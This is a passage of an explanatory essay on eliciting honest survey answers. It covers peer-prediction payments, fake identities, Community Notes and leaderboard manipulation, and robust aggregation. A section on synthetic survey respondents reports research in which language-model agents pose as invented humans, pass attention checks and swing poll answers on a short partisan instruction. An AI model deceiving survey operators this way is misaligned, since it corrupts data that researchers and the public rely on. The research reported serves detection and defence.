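Honesty is rarely the only equilibrium. If all passengers say "bad" whatever their ride was like, each of them gets $4.76 under the first set of payments, while honest passengers get $2.09 on average. In the Peer Truth Serum, respondents earn the most if they all agree to give the answer with the smallest published share.

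One remedy is to pay only for agreement beyond chance. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh designed such a method in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) for work like labelling images or grading other students' assignments, where the quality of an answer depends on how much effort people put in. It compares two people's answers on a task they both did, then subtracts the rate at which their answers to unrelated tasks match.

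Suppose passengers rate several routes, each of which is independently good or poor. Two honest passengers give matching ratings 62.5% of the time when they rate the same route and 54.5% of the time when they rate different routes. If the town hall pays $10 for a match on the same route and deducts $10 for a match on different routes, they earn 80 cents on average. Passengers who always say "bad" match equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing. But the method needs many similar questions that people approach in the same way, and a town usually has only one bus budget to set.

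Choice-matching discourages uniform answers by paying nothing when any option goes unchosen. Cvitanić and colleagues show that if people with the same opinion behave alike, every strict equilibrium is either honest or a relabelling, in which everyone who means "good" says "bad" and vice versa. Relabelling pays no better than honesty, so people have little reason to settle on it.

### From shared experiences to preferences

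The case for using these payments when preferences are imputed goes roughly like this:

1. People's preferences are related, since otherwise the town hall couldn't impute them.
2. A respondent's true preference therefore helps to predict what other respondents will say.
3. The town hall can use this to make lying reduce a respondent's expected payment.
4. It can make this loss larger than anything the respondent would gain by changing the outcome.
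5. Respondents expect the others to be honest.

If all five hold, respondents will tell the truth.

The bus ride was evidence about the quality of the service, which is the same for everyone. A taste for night buses can instead be evidence about how common that taste is. If the good and the poor service are replaced with two kinds of town, one where 85% of people want a night bus and one where 45% do, all the probabilities above stay the same. This works only if respondents are uncertain which kind of town they live in. If everyone already knows that 65% want a night bus, respondents learn nothing about their peers from their own wish, and no comparison can reveal a lie. Cvitanić and colleagues mention gender as an example of a characteristic whose distribution people already know. But psychologists have often found that people's predictions of others' answers lean towards their own, which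 supports the second premise.

Tastes also differ systematically between groups. In Miller and colleagues' example, fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies would rate the same film in opposite ways. They suggest taking the forecasts from the algorithms that recommender systems already use to predict ratings. The model that imputes preferences would then also determine the payments. This is convenient, but a model fitted to slanted answers would produce slanted forecasts, and the payments would reward people for agreeing with them.

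A model can impute preferences from district and age alone, but a payment based on other people's answers works only if the respondent's answer adds something to what the town hall already knows about them. In the partial-pooling example, the variance of opinions was three times as large within districts as between them, so the ideal budgets of two neighbours have a correlation of 1/4. Once the town-wide average is known, the ideal budgets of people in different districts are uncorrelated. The lone respondent has so much weight because none of their neighbours were sampled, which also leaves the town hall with nobody suitable to compare them with.

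The fifth premise is fragile even when the others hold. Suppose passengers expect 12% of their peers to say "bad" whatever happened. Under the first set of payments, "bad" is then the more profitable answer even after a good ride. A group that wants money for the route could therefore agree to lie, collect payments for matching each other, and give honest passengers a reason to join in. Faltings and colleagues report that in simulations of air-pollution sensors, it took a majority of the participants to game their scheme, but sensors that measure the same air presumably agree much more closely than people do about buses.

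### The payment against the stake

The fourth premise comes down to an inequality. Let w be a respondent's weight, s the amount they gain for each unit that the outcome moves their way, and d the size of the lie in units. Lying moves the outcome by wd, which is worth wds to them. If it also lowers their expected payment by L, honesty is better when

L > w × d × s.

For a yes-or-no question d is 1, so the expected loss of payment has to exceed the respondent's weight times their stake.

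Suppose the town hall will upgrade the bus service in proportion to the share of bad rides reported, and a passenger who had a good ride would gain $200 from a full upgrade. If 1,000 passengers answer and their answers count equally, falsely saying "bad" is worth 0.001 × $200 = 20 cents to this passenger. Under the first set of payments the lie costs 65 cents, so the passenger does better by answering honestly. The town hall could cut the payments by two thirds, to an average of about 70 cents per person, and still get honest answers.

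With the lone respondent's weight of 0.2, the same lie is worth $40. The payments would have to be 62 times as large: $176 for a match on "good" and $294 for a match on "bad". A town might just be willing to pay one person that much. But the lone respondent's answer is less informative about people in the other district than about neighbours. If the two forecasts differed by a tenth as much as before, the payments would have to rise to about $1,600 and $3,000, and if the forecasts were the same, no payment would be enough.

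The total cost depends little on the sample size. In this example, the average payment has to be about 3.2 times what a respondent could gain by lying. With 1,000 equal respondents, each could gain a thousandth of the stake, so the survey costs about 3.2 times one person's stake, or $645, and surveying 10,000 people would cost the same.

The town hall rarely knows what each passenger stands to gain or lose. If one of the 1,000 passengers works for a contractor and would gain $100,000 from the upgrade, and the town hall can't tell which one, it has to offer everyone payments large enough to keep that person honest. This would cost about $320,000, more than the contractor's employee could gain from the upgrade. Miller and colleagues say that a designer can make raters ignore any conflict of interest up to a chosen amount, but the designer has to choose that amount. They add that large payments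 may also induce people to put in more effort than their ratings are worth. A Clarke charge can be set without knowing the stakes in advance because it is based on the harm to others, but it can't get honest answers about how often people ride the bus, whereas comparison payments in principle could.

### Do the payments make people more honest?

Experiments have given mildly encouraging results. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec told some of them that a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on their Bayesian Truth Serum score, and that honest answers would raise it. In this group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the control group, and 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6%. Few people would falsely confess to such things, so the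 higher figures are probably closer to the truth.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly on questions about what people recognise, where a researcher can include invented items and see who claims to know them. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, used questions whose honest answers follow a known distribution, such as the results of dice rolled in private, and found that the method improved honesty.

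The payment formula may not have been responsible. Cvitanić and colleagues note that researchers in earlier tests told respondents that honesty would pay and that they didn't need to understand the formula. People who believed this might have answered the same way under a formula that didn't reward honesty. Miller and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which people did learn, with training and feedback, that honesty was their best response to a proper score.

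Other tests measured accuracy. Faltings and colleagues randomly assigned users of Swissnoise, a public prediction website, to the Peer Truth Serum or to a conventional prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. The two methods were about equally accurate. The researchers also used a bonus for uncommon answers to correct a bias among online workers, who tend to overestimate a count of 50 after a series of tasks where the count was 100.

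None of these experiments tested whether the payment outweighs a respondent's stake in a public decision. They suggest that comparison payments can reduce carelessness and embarrassment, but a respondent who wants to change a budget has a different motive.

### When nobody can be checked against anyone else

If people's information is completely independent, comparing their answers can't expose a lie. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) studies what a decision-maker can still achieve in this case without payments.

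In a version of their example, a council is considering a new bus line. One resident knows the demand on the east side of town and another knows the demand on the west side. Each demand is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The council values the line at the sum of the two, but the residents value it at 3 more, so they always want it. A resident who knew both figures would report whatever got the line built, and the council would learn nothing.

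With two residents, the council can commit to rejecting the line if the reported sum is negative, building it if the sum is 0, and building it with probability one third if the sum is 1 or 2. A resident who exaggerates by one step gains 2 if the true sum is −1, because the council then builds a line worth 2 to them. They lose 2 if the true sum is 0, because the chance of getting a line worth 3 to them falls from 1 to one third. These cases are equally likely, so exaggeration gains nothing on average. The council's average benefit is 4/27, or about 0.15, compared with 0.44 if it knew the truth. A rule that also depends on which resident gave which report raises this only to 0.16.

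For a large population, Best and colleagues show that the optimal rule is to accept a project when its estimated value falls in a middle range and reject it when the estimate is low or extremely high. Honest answers seldom produce an extremely high estimate, so these rejections do the council little harm, while exaggeration makes such estimates relatively more likely. However many people it asks, the council still does worse than it would with full information, because a larger population in their model only divides the same information into smaller pieces. If respondents are too strongly biased towards the project, the optimal rule is to reject it whatever they say.

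The rule works only if the council can keep its word and sometimes turn down a project that both it and the residents want, which would be hard to defend in public. It also doesn't carry over directly to imputation, which needs related preferences. But it shows that the town hall could treat an unusually convenient answer with suspicion, if it announced the rule beforehand, even when it can hardly compare that answer with anyone else's, as in the small district.

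## Coordinated groups and fake respondents

A rule that gives each respondent a reason to be honest may still reward people who plan their answers together, such as Eric and Fay with the bus shelter, or passengers who all agree to say "bad". Group-strategyproof rules such as the median prevent this, but only if every answer comes from a different person who cares about the result. That condition may not hold online, where one person can have several accounts and software can fill in a survey.

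### The price of an extra identity

Suppose five residents want bus budgets of 20, 30, 45, 60 and 80, and the town adopts the median, 45. The resident who wants 60 can't raise it by exaggerating, and nobody at or below 45 would agree to help, because a higher budget would be further from what they want. But this resident can do it without their help by submitting two extra answers of 100 under invented names, which makes the median of the seven answers 60.

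A fake identity defeats the Clarke mechanism as well. Dana can avoid her $40 charge for the shelter by inventing a neighbour. If they each claim to value it at $100, the total is $160 and would stay positive if either one were removed, so neither is pivotal and Dana pays nothing. In peer prediction, someone with enough accounts will sometimes earn money because their own accounts agree with each other.

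These rules treat an invented person's answer like any other, so the incentive to invent people depends on what an extra identity costs. In the case of the bus upgrade that depends on the share of bad rides reported, suppose 350 of 1,000 passengers report one. One more bad report raises the share by 0.065 percentage points, which is worth 13 cents to the passenger with $200 at stake and $65 to the contractor's employee with $100,000 at stake. If an identity costs $3, the passenger has no reason to invent one, but the employee would do best to invent about 3,650, at a cost of around $11,000.

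A designer can make fake accounts more expensive by asking for a phone number or an identity document, but this turns away some honest people and doesn't stop real people from renting out their accounts. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites research that put the price of engagement from 100 real users at 80 cents to $3.

### Manufactured agreement on Community Notes

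X's Community Notes system shows a fact-checking note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which should make it harder for one side to manipulate the system with a large number of votes. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied how well the algorithm behind this rule withstands coordinated raters.

The algorithm is a form of matrix factorization. It predicts user u's rating of note n as

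μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,

where μ is the average rating and i_u is the user's general leniency. The user's position f_u lies on a single scale that mostly tracks political orientation, and f_n measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's bridging score. X normally requires it to exceed 0.40.

With the users' positions fixed, this means fitting a straight line to a note's ratings. The slope measures one-sided appeal, and the bridging score is the line's height at the middle of the scale. A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". For a typical user, the average and the leniency term add up to 0.34, which leaves 0.66 for the line to fit if the rating is "helpful" and −0.34 if it is "not helpful".

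Suppose 100 users at 0.5 on the scale rate a note helpful and five users at −0.5 rate it unhelpful. If we ignore the penalties that keep the estimates moderate, the line runs from −0.34 at −0.5 to 0.66 at 0.5, so the bridging score is 0.16. The note fails despite 95% approval, and a thousand more supporters at 0.5 wouldn't change its score. But if five more users at −0.5 rate the note helpful, the average at −0.5 rises to 0.16 and the bridging score to 0.41.

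However, the algorithm's only evidence of people's politics is how they rated earlier notes. Accounts that belong to one group can therefore appear to hold very different views, so that their later agreement looks like support from across the political spectrum. In a simulation with X's published data, Selvam and colleagues found that 100 such accounts could reach positions from −0.4 to 0.4 after 100 ratings each.

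They then estimated how many more ratings recent notes would need to cross the threshold. The table shows the share that would need fewer than ten.

| Notes with a bridging score below | Added raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Added raters between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

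The paper reports that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could cross the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. This figure assumes that the added raters can occupy any position found among real users. It drops to 7.0% if they are limited to the range that the simulated accounts reached. "Lower-quality" means only that a note scored below the median, and such a note may well be accurate. Most of the vulnerable notes were already fairly close to the threshold, and hardly any came from the lowest quarter.

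Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's bridging score. This can happen when a note's raters are clustered on one side and someone further out on the same side rates it unhelpful. The low rating tilts the line and raises it in the middle, much as the bus respondent 10 km out could raise the prediction for the centre by giving a lower answer.

These results are for the core algorithm alone. X's full system also checks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale, although this adds little protection against accounts that already appear to come from both sides. A note that becomes visible also attracts new ratings, which may bring it down again. On the other hand, the researchers searched for the best ratings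 one at a time, so the true minimum may be lower for some notes. The 10.7% is therefore not an estimate of how many notes a group could push through on X today.

### Raising the price on Community Notes

Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings cost $30.50. Of this, $30 pays for a month of phone service for ten accounts, each of which needs a verified number, and 50 cents pays for the time spent on the ratings. Accounts must also be at least six months old, but the estimate doesn't include any cost for the wait. A group could spread the cost by using the same accounts on many notes, but this would make them easier to detect.

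The researchers developed a filter that X has since deployed. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X asked contributors for, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the ordinary score. X could instead require a higher score or more ratings before showing a note, but that would delay good notes too, and 88% of notes in the data were already waiting for more ratings.

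People can normally choose which notes to rate, so a group can send all its accounts to the same one. The filter works because X chooses the raters at random, which makes the group's influence depend on its share of all contributors. If X asks 1% of contributors about each note, a group needs about 100 accounts for every rating it can expect to place, and the cost per note rises from about $30 to $3,000. This increase was calculated from the cost model, not measured in a test of the filter.

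Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author previously interned on the team. These ties presumably helped get the filter deployed before the paper came out. People responsible for the system therefore also helped decide which parts of it to test. Outsiders can check much of the work because X publishes its code and its ratings, with a 48-hour delay. This openness also makes it easier for a group to predict how the algorithm will treat its accounts, and Selvam and colleagues see no good way to prevent this without giving up transparency.

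### Votes that move a leaderboard

On sites such as LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The rankings influence customers and investors, so the models' developers have a large stake in them. The sites usually turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, so here too, votes involving a third language model can change the order of two others.

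Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues measured this effect in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), using about 100,000 recorded votes on 55 models. A vote may change even the score of a model outside the comparison, because that score depends on how strong the model's past opponents appear to be.

For each model in turn, the researchers added up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the total, on randomly drawn pairs, and always cast the vote that helped that model most. If all pairs are equally likely, fewer than 4% include that model. Even so, models rose by up to 20 places. Of the 55 models, 23 rose by more than ten, and eight could reach the top five. Many could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes. A model rises most easily when several others are just above it, so a gain of many places can reflect a fairly small change in score.

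These results assume that the voter knows which models produced the answers. The sites try to hide this, but Fleisig and colleagues could identify downloadable models from the text alone with over 80% precision, and proprietary models less reliably.

A company can manipulate a ranking without false votes. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when all the added comparisons were in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Every vote could be honest, but the questions are no longer a fair sample. A company could also submit extra copies of *other* models that its own model usually beats and its rivals don't. Ten copies of one well-chosen model lifted others by up to 15 places, although most gained between one and seven. These copies are also fake identities, but among the candidates rather than the voters. Even without manipulation, including or excluding a single company's family of models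 moved others by up to four places.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest reducing the effect of copies by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight but raised the average gain from 2.74 places to 2.81. Elections in two Pacific island countries offer a similar comparison. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented effective strategic voting and nomination there. Nauru uses a variant that gives much less weight to voters' lower choices, and the same tactics seem far less effective.

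The researchers didn't try to move a live ranking. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's total votes. LMArena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million, so 10% would be more than 500,000. Casting that many would be hard if each voter needed a verified account, but much easier if people could vote repeatedly without logging in. Logins would also help a site spot voters whose choices always favour the same model.

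### Synthetic survey respondents

Most fake respondents in online surveys seem to want the payment. They can badly damage the data, but they have no reason to push the result in a particular direction. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) considered what someone who wanted to change the result could do.

Westwood wrote a program that uses a language model to complete surveys as an invented person, keeping track of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. Without an instruction to favour a party, 38% of the invented people chose the Republican candidate for president in 2028. A short pro-Republican instruction raised that to 97%, and a pro-Democratic one lowered it to 1%. The party affiliations they reported hardly changed, so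 weighting by party wouldn't correct the slant.

Westwood then calculated how many synthetic respondents would have changed the results of seven national polls from the final week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 would have reversed which candidate was leading. The number is small because a one-point lead in a sample of 1,600 is only 16 people, and if all answers count equally, each added supporter of the trailing candidate reduces the lead by one.

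Such a small lead means little statistically, with or without fake respondents. Putting the other candidate ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken between 55 and 97 fake respondents. Averaging several polls gives only limited protection. In a simulated series of ten polls with 1,500 respondents each, fewer than 30 synthetic respondents in each of five polls could make a narrow lead look like a tie. Weighting might lower all of these numbers, because an invented person can claim to belong to a group that the poll has trouble reaching.

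These figures are calculated and have not been tested on a real poll. To influence a real poll, the synthetic respondents would need accounts on a survey panel, and the pollster would have to select them. Westwood considers surveys that anyone can join the most exposed. Surveys that recruit people through random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune, since nobody can volunteer for them.

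Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this overstates the threat. They say that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than surviving on a managed panel, where companies follow each account over time, check its device and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, so nobody can reproduce the central results. There are obvious reasons not to publish such a program, but the objection is still valid. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026, and the group then posted it unchanged. One of them works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and another used to advise it.

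### How many respondents are fake?

Estimates of the share of fake respondents vary widely. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They suspected that AI agents made up 11–16% of respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but no more than 1% from any other platform. The suspected agents also gave poor answers, which suggests they were simple scripts of the kind that have existed for years. The researchers found that differences in the quality of human respondents' answers were a much larger problem.

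Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for this study and created the detection tool. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, objected that outsiders can't check the results because the company hasn't given them access to the tool.

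Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used a different set of tests and found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed them, depending on the platform. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed. The choice of tests and platforms may explain part of the gap between the studies, but the gap is too wide for either study to settle the matter.

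Even at the lower estimate, fake respondents could matter in close polls. If 1% of a sample of 1,600 is fake, that is 16 respondents, within Westwood's range of 10 to 52. Those who only want the payment needn't favour any candidate, but 16 who all support the same one could reverse a narrow lead. Low prevalence is good evidence that few people are doing this at present, but weaker evidence that a group would find it hard to do.

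AI agents can now complete surveys for almost nothing. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Three used only freely available software and cost nothing beyond electricity. The others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Each agent failed at least one check for bots, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents differed most clearly from the 3,242 people who had taken the survey in their free-text answers, and the three free agents were the easiest to recognise from these answers.

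The agents had instructions to present themselves as human, and only one regularly disclosed that it was an AI. By contrast, agents in the experiments for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often identified themselves as AI and refused to complete surveys that were not meant for them. Westwood's results show that a simple instruction can be enough to change this behavior.

If answers cost almost nothing, the remaining obstacle is getting a believable account. Rothschild and colleagues may be right that one is expensive to build up on a well-run panel, but nobody seems to have published a price for it, like the $3 figure for Community Notes. Rilla and colleagues recommend stronger identity checks and more analysis of free-text answers.

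### Coordination on behalf of others

Coordinated answers can also come from real people with unselfish aims. Fedorova and colleagues studied campaigns in which users deliberately engage with content that they think a recommender system is suppressing, such as books by writers from marginalised groups. In their model, the system can learn only the strongest patterns in people's ratings. If a minority's tastes are very different from the majority's, the system may miss them entirely and recommend popular items to everyone.

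Suppose 100 mainstream readers rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while nine other readers do the reverse. The model measures a pattern's strength by its *singular value*, which here is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings. The mainstream pattern has a strength of 10, and the minority pattern has a strength of 3. If the system keeps only patterns stronger than 4, it retains no information about the nine readers and recommends the popular book to them as well.

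Now suppose 50 of the mainstream readers rate the niche book 0.6, although it doesn't interest them. The strength of the second pattern rises to about 4.03, so the system keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to the nine readers. It still recommends the popular book to the 50 campaigners, who rate that book more highly. The false ratings therefore give nine people a better recommendation and leave nobody worse off. If the campaigners rated the niche book only 0.5, the second pattern would still be too weak, and if they rated it above 1, the system would start recommending it to them too.

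Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a campaign can leave every user at least as well off when the two groups' tastes differ enough and the false ratings fall within the right range. The platform can also benefit, from better recommendations or more activity. They also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved considerably, and the system's overall accuracy hardly changed. However, the simulated campaign included 80% of the users who mainly read the most popular books, a share few real campaigns could reach. Members also have to know what the minority wants and agree on how far to exaggerate.

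Smaller groups can have a large effect on a narrower target. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) simulates fans who change the order of songs in their playlists to promote a little-known artist. It measures success by *amplification*, which is 1 if the song's share of recommendations matches its share of the training data. De Toni and colleagues report that a group controlling as little as 0.01% of the data could make the artist considerably more visible. Whether that makes recommendations fairer depends on whether other listeners like the song.

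De Toni and colleagues studied a harmful campaign against a proposed safety feature. The feature uses clicks on a "Not Interested" button to keep the average share of unwanted videos below a chosen limit. It predicts how likely each video is to be unwanted and removes those above a threshold that is the same for all users. If a group clicks the button on videos that nobody else minds, the system has to filter more strictly for everyone. Suppose the limit is 2%, and 1% of the users whose clicks set the filter reject everything they see. They account for half of that 2%, so the system has to keep the share of unwanted videos below about 1% for the others.

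The system fills the resulting gaps with videos that people have already watched. In simulations with data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, about 40 users, or 1% of the total, reduced the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20%. In the most extreme case, up to 80% of recommended videos were repeats. A small group can easily dominate the signal because so few people normally click the button.

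The 20% is a worst case, in which the group knows the platform's hidden predictions. When a group of 0.2% each rejected a tenth of their videos, quality dropped by about 10% if they knew the predictions and by about 2% if they went by the number of likes instead. The groups also couldn't suppress a chosen type of video. Rejecting videos with a particular tag reduced those videos' exposure no more than rejecting the same number at random, because the filter uses only each video's predicted risk, not its topic.

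De Toni and colleagues propose setting a separate filter level for each user, based only on that user's own clicks. In their simulations, this removed about 99% of the repeats. It would also protect other people from users who, in good faith, click the button unusually often. But if a recommender system went further and based all its predictions for a person only on that person's own behaviour, the 50 mainstream readers could no longer help the other nine. The system would also lose most of its information about people who have rated very little.

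## How much manipulation robust aggregation can withstand

Incentives for honesty do little against someone who buys accounts in bulk or wants a survey to fail. A designer can still limit the damage with *robust aggregation*, a way of combining answers that bounds how far a limited share of false ones can move the result.

### The breakdown point

The usual measure of robustness is the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the answers that someone would have to replace to move the result as far as they like. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces the idea to Hodges in 1967 and its finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

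Suppose a survey asks nine residents how many dollars a year a bus service is worth to them. Their honest answers would be $20, $25, $30 and so on up to $60, but the two residents with the lowest values give the same false answer, either $100 or $10,000. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of answers at each end and averages the rest.

| Rule | Honest answers | Two say $100 | Two say $10,000 | Breakdown point |
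|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $40 | $57 | $2,257 | 1/9 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one at each end | $40 | $55 | $1,469 | 2/9 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | $40 | $50 | $50 | 3/9 |
| Median | $40 | $50 | $50 | 5/9 |

In a large sample, the median's breakdown point is close to one half. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), no rule can do better if adding $10 to every answer adds $10 to its result. If half of the answers are false and look like the honest ones plus $10,000, the data don't show which half to believe. The condition about adding $10 is needed because a rule that always reports $40 never breaks down, even though it ignores every answer.

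False answers can move the result substantially before it breaks down. Four would raise the median from $40 to $60, the highest honest value. The size of the possible shift depends on how much honest respondents disagree. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) studies a broad class of robust rules whose error is bounded by the variance of the honest inputs. If honest respondents are in the majority and all give the same answer, these rules recover it exactly.

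### Half of which answers?

When a model imputes preferences group by group, the share of false answers within each group matters more than the share in the whole sample. If a small district has only one respondent, a false answer from that person is enough to distort the preferences imputed to the whole district, whatever aggregation rule the town hall uses.

Somewhat larger groups can still have a majority of false answers by chance. If 20% of residents would answer falsely, this happens in about 10% of random samples of three and about 2% of random samples of nine. In a survey with 100 groups of three, even the median would therefore follow the false answers in about ten groups on average. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes the same problem in *federated learning*, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. If the server draws a few participants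 at random for each round, some rounds may have a dishonest majority even though most participants are honest.

A weighted median breaks down once false answers carry half of the total weight, however few people gave them. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested this on medical data from small groups of hospitals that train a shared model by sending their proposed changes to a central server. In one group of six, a single centre held 53.4% of the training data, so under a median weighted by data, the shared model followed that centre. When the centre sent corrupted changes, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing. Judged only by the number of attackers, one in six, the median would have seemed safe.

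### A cap on each person's effect

On a large platform, some items may have no honest ratings, and a single malicious user can then set the median. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) therefore cap each person's effect instead of relying on an honest majority. Removing any one person's ratings must not change any item's score by more than a chosen amount L, so m malicious people can move a score by at most m × L, even if nobody else has rated the item.

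One way to achieve this is to choose the score z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ_i|,

where θ_i is person i's rating and zero is the default score. Without the first term, the answer would be the median. With it, each rating can pull the score away from zero by at most L. If L is 0.5 and one person gives a new item a 10, the median is 10 but the capped score is only 0.5.

The cap also limits honest people's influence. If everyone who rates the item sincerely gives it a 10, the score takes 20 ratings to reach 10, or 40 if the designer halves L. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether every method faces this trade-off. They simulated 150 voters and 300 items with a fuller version of the method, which also adjusts for differences in how people use the rating scale. The cap reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and helped when some voters were malicious. But when ratings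 were very sparse, the method did worse than a simpler one even without malicious voters, because too few people had rated the same items for it to compare their scales.

### Robustness and truthfulness

Robustness limits how far a lie can move the result, while truthfulness means that no one gains by lying. The median has both properties when people are choosing a single number, but a rule can easily have one without the other.

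Suppose a town adopts the highest budget that anyone names. Residents who want less can't lower that figure, and the resident who wants the most already gets it. Nobody can gain by lying, so the rule is strategyproof, but one saboteur, or one person who types an extra zero by mistake, can set the budget.

The trimmed mean has the opposite problem, because one false answer can't change the result much but several people have a reason to give one. If the nine residents' ideal budgets are 20, 25 and so on up to 60, dropping the highest and lowest gives a budget of 40. The resident who wants 50 can raise it to 41.4 by answering 100.

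The *geometric median* extends the median to answers with several parts, such as a preferred location for a bus stop on a map. It is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's answers, and designers often use it to protect against corrupted data. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) shows that a respondent can still bring the result closer to their own ideal by misreporting, and that there is no general upper bound on the factor by which they gain. A town that adopted it to guard against sabotage could therefore give ordinary residents an incentive to misreport their preferences.

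A truthful rule works if the designer has guessed correctly what respondents want, and a robust rule works if the designer has guessed correctly how many answers are false. The number of false answers may be easier to guess on a platform that knows roughly what a fake account costs, and what respondents want is probably easier to guess in a small town.

### A bound for recommender systems

Recommender systems have an advantage over the town hall, because they can often check their predictions against what a person says next. Yan and Van Roy (2010), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, use this to bound the harm that fake users can do. *Collaborative filtering* means predicting a person's ratings from those of other users. If a share r of the users in the data are fake, and the person receiving recommendations has rated n items, the average distortion of the predictions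 for those items is at most

(1/n) ln(1/(1 − r)).

Distortion here is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bound applies to *linear* methods, for which training on two sets of users together gives a weighted average of the results of training on each set alone. The bound holds even if the manipulators work together and know every honest rating.

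For the proof, let P be the probabilities that the method would assign to complete lists of ratings if it learned only from honest users. Let G be the probabilities it would assign if it learned only from fake users, and Q the probabilities if it learned from both. Linearity means that Q = (1 − r)P + rG.

1. For any list of ratings, Q is at least (1 − r)P, so the ratio P/Q is at most 1/(1 − r).
2. The divergence between P and Q is the average of ln(P/Q) over lists drawn from P. It is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)).
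3. The divergence for a complete list equals the sum of the expected divergences for one prediction after another, each made with knowledge of the ratings so far. The first n predictions can't use up more than the total, so their average is at most the total divided by n.

Fake data lose weight each time they predict a person's rating badly, and they do no harm when they predict it well.

Suppose 10% of users are fake and the person has rated 21 items. Then ln(1/0.9) is 0.105, and dividing by 21 gives 0.0050. If ratings are either "like" or "dislike", the share of correct predictions drops by at most the square root of half this number, or about 0.05. A system that would otherwise be right 80% of the time is then right at least about 75% of the time. If half of all users were fake, the same limit on the drop would require 139 ratings.

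Common *nearest-neighbour* methods, which copy the ratings of the most similar users, have no such guarantee. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which every honest user has a fake twin that matches all of the user's ratings and rates the remaining items wrongly. However many items a person rates, fake twins remain among the nearest neighbours, so the distortion never shrinks.

Yan and Van Roy also tested the methods on Netflix data. They used 4,000 real users as honest training data and added enough fake ones to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The fake users gave top marks to 250 of the 500 films and plausible random ratings to others. Each method then predicted up to 40 ratings for each of 1,000 other users. The linear method and a second method that behaves like a linear one when it has enough data both stayed below the theoretical limit throughout. The nearest-neighbour method far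 exceeded it. Without manipulation, the nearest-neighbour method was also the least accurate of the three for users with long histories. All three were less accurate than Netflix's own system at the time, although Yan and Van Roy hadn't tuned them for accuracy.

### An average over items, for people who rate

The guarantee covers the average over all the items a person rates, but a manipulator usually cares about only one. Suppose honest users all dislike a certain film, while fake users like it and rate everything else just as honest users do. The person's other ratings then don't help distinguish the fake users from the honest ones, so the fake users keep their full share of the weight. With 10% fake users, the predicted chance that the person will like the film rises from zero to 10%, and with 50% it rises to 50%, however many other films the person has rated. Yan and Van Roy say that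 their result doesn't protect individual products. They chose an average because a system usually doesn't know what its manipulators want.

The bound also relies on the person's own ratings, so for someone who has supplied none, the fake data keep their full share in every prediction. A website can ask new users to rate 21 items before recommending anything, but a town hall can't do this with the 199 neighbours it didn't sample. The guarantee is also weaker for people with unusual tastes, because the proof assumes that the person's ratings follow the pattern of the honest data.

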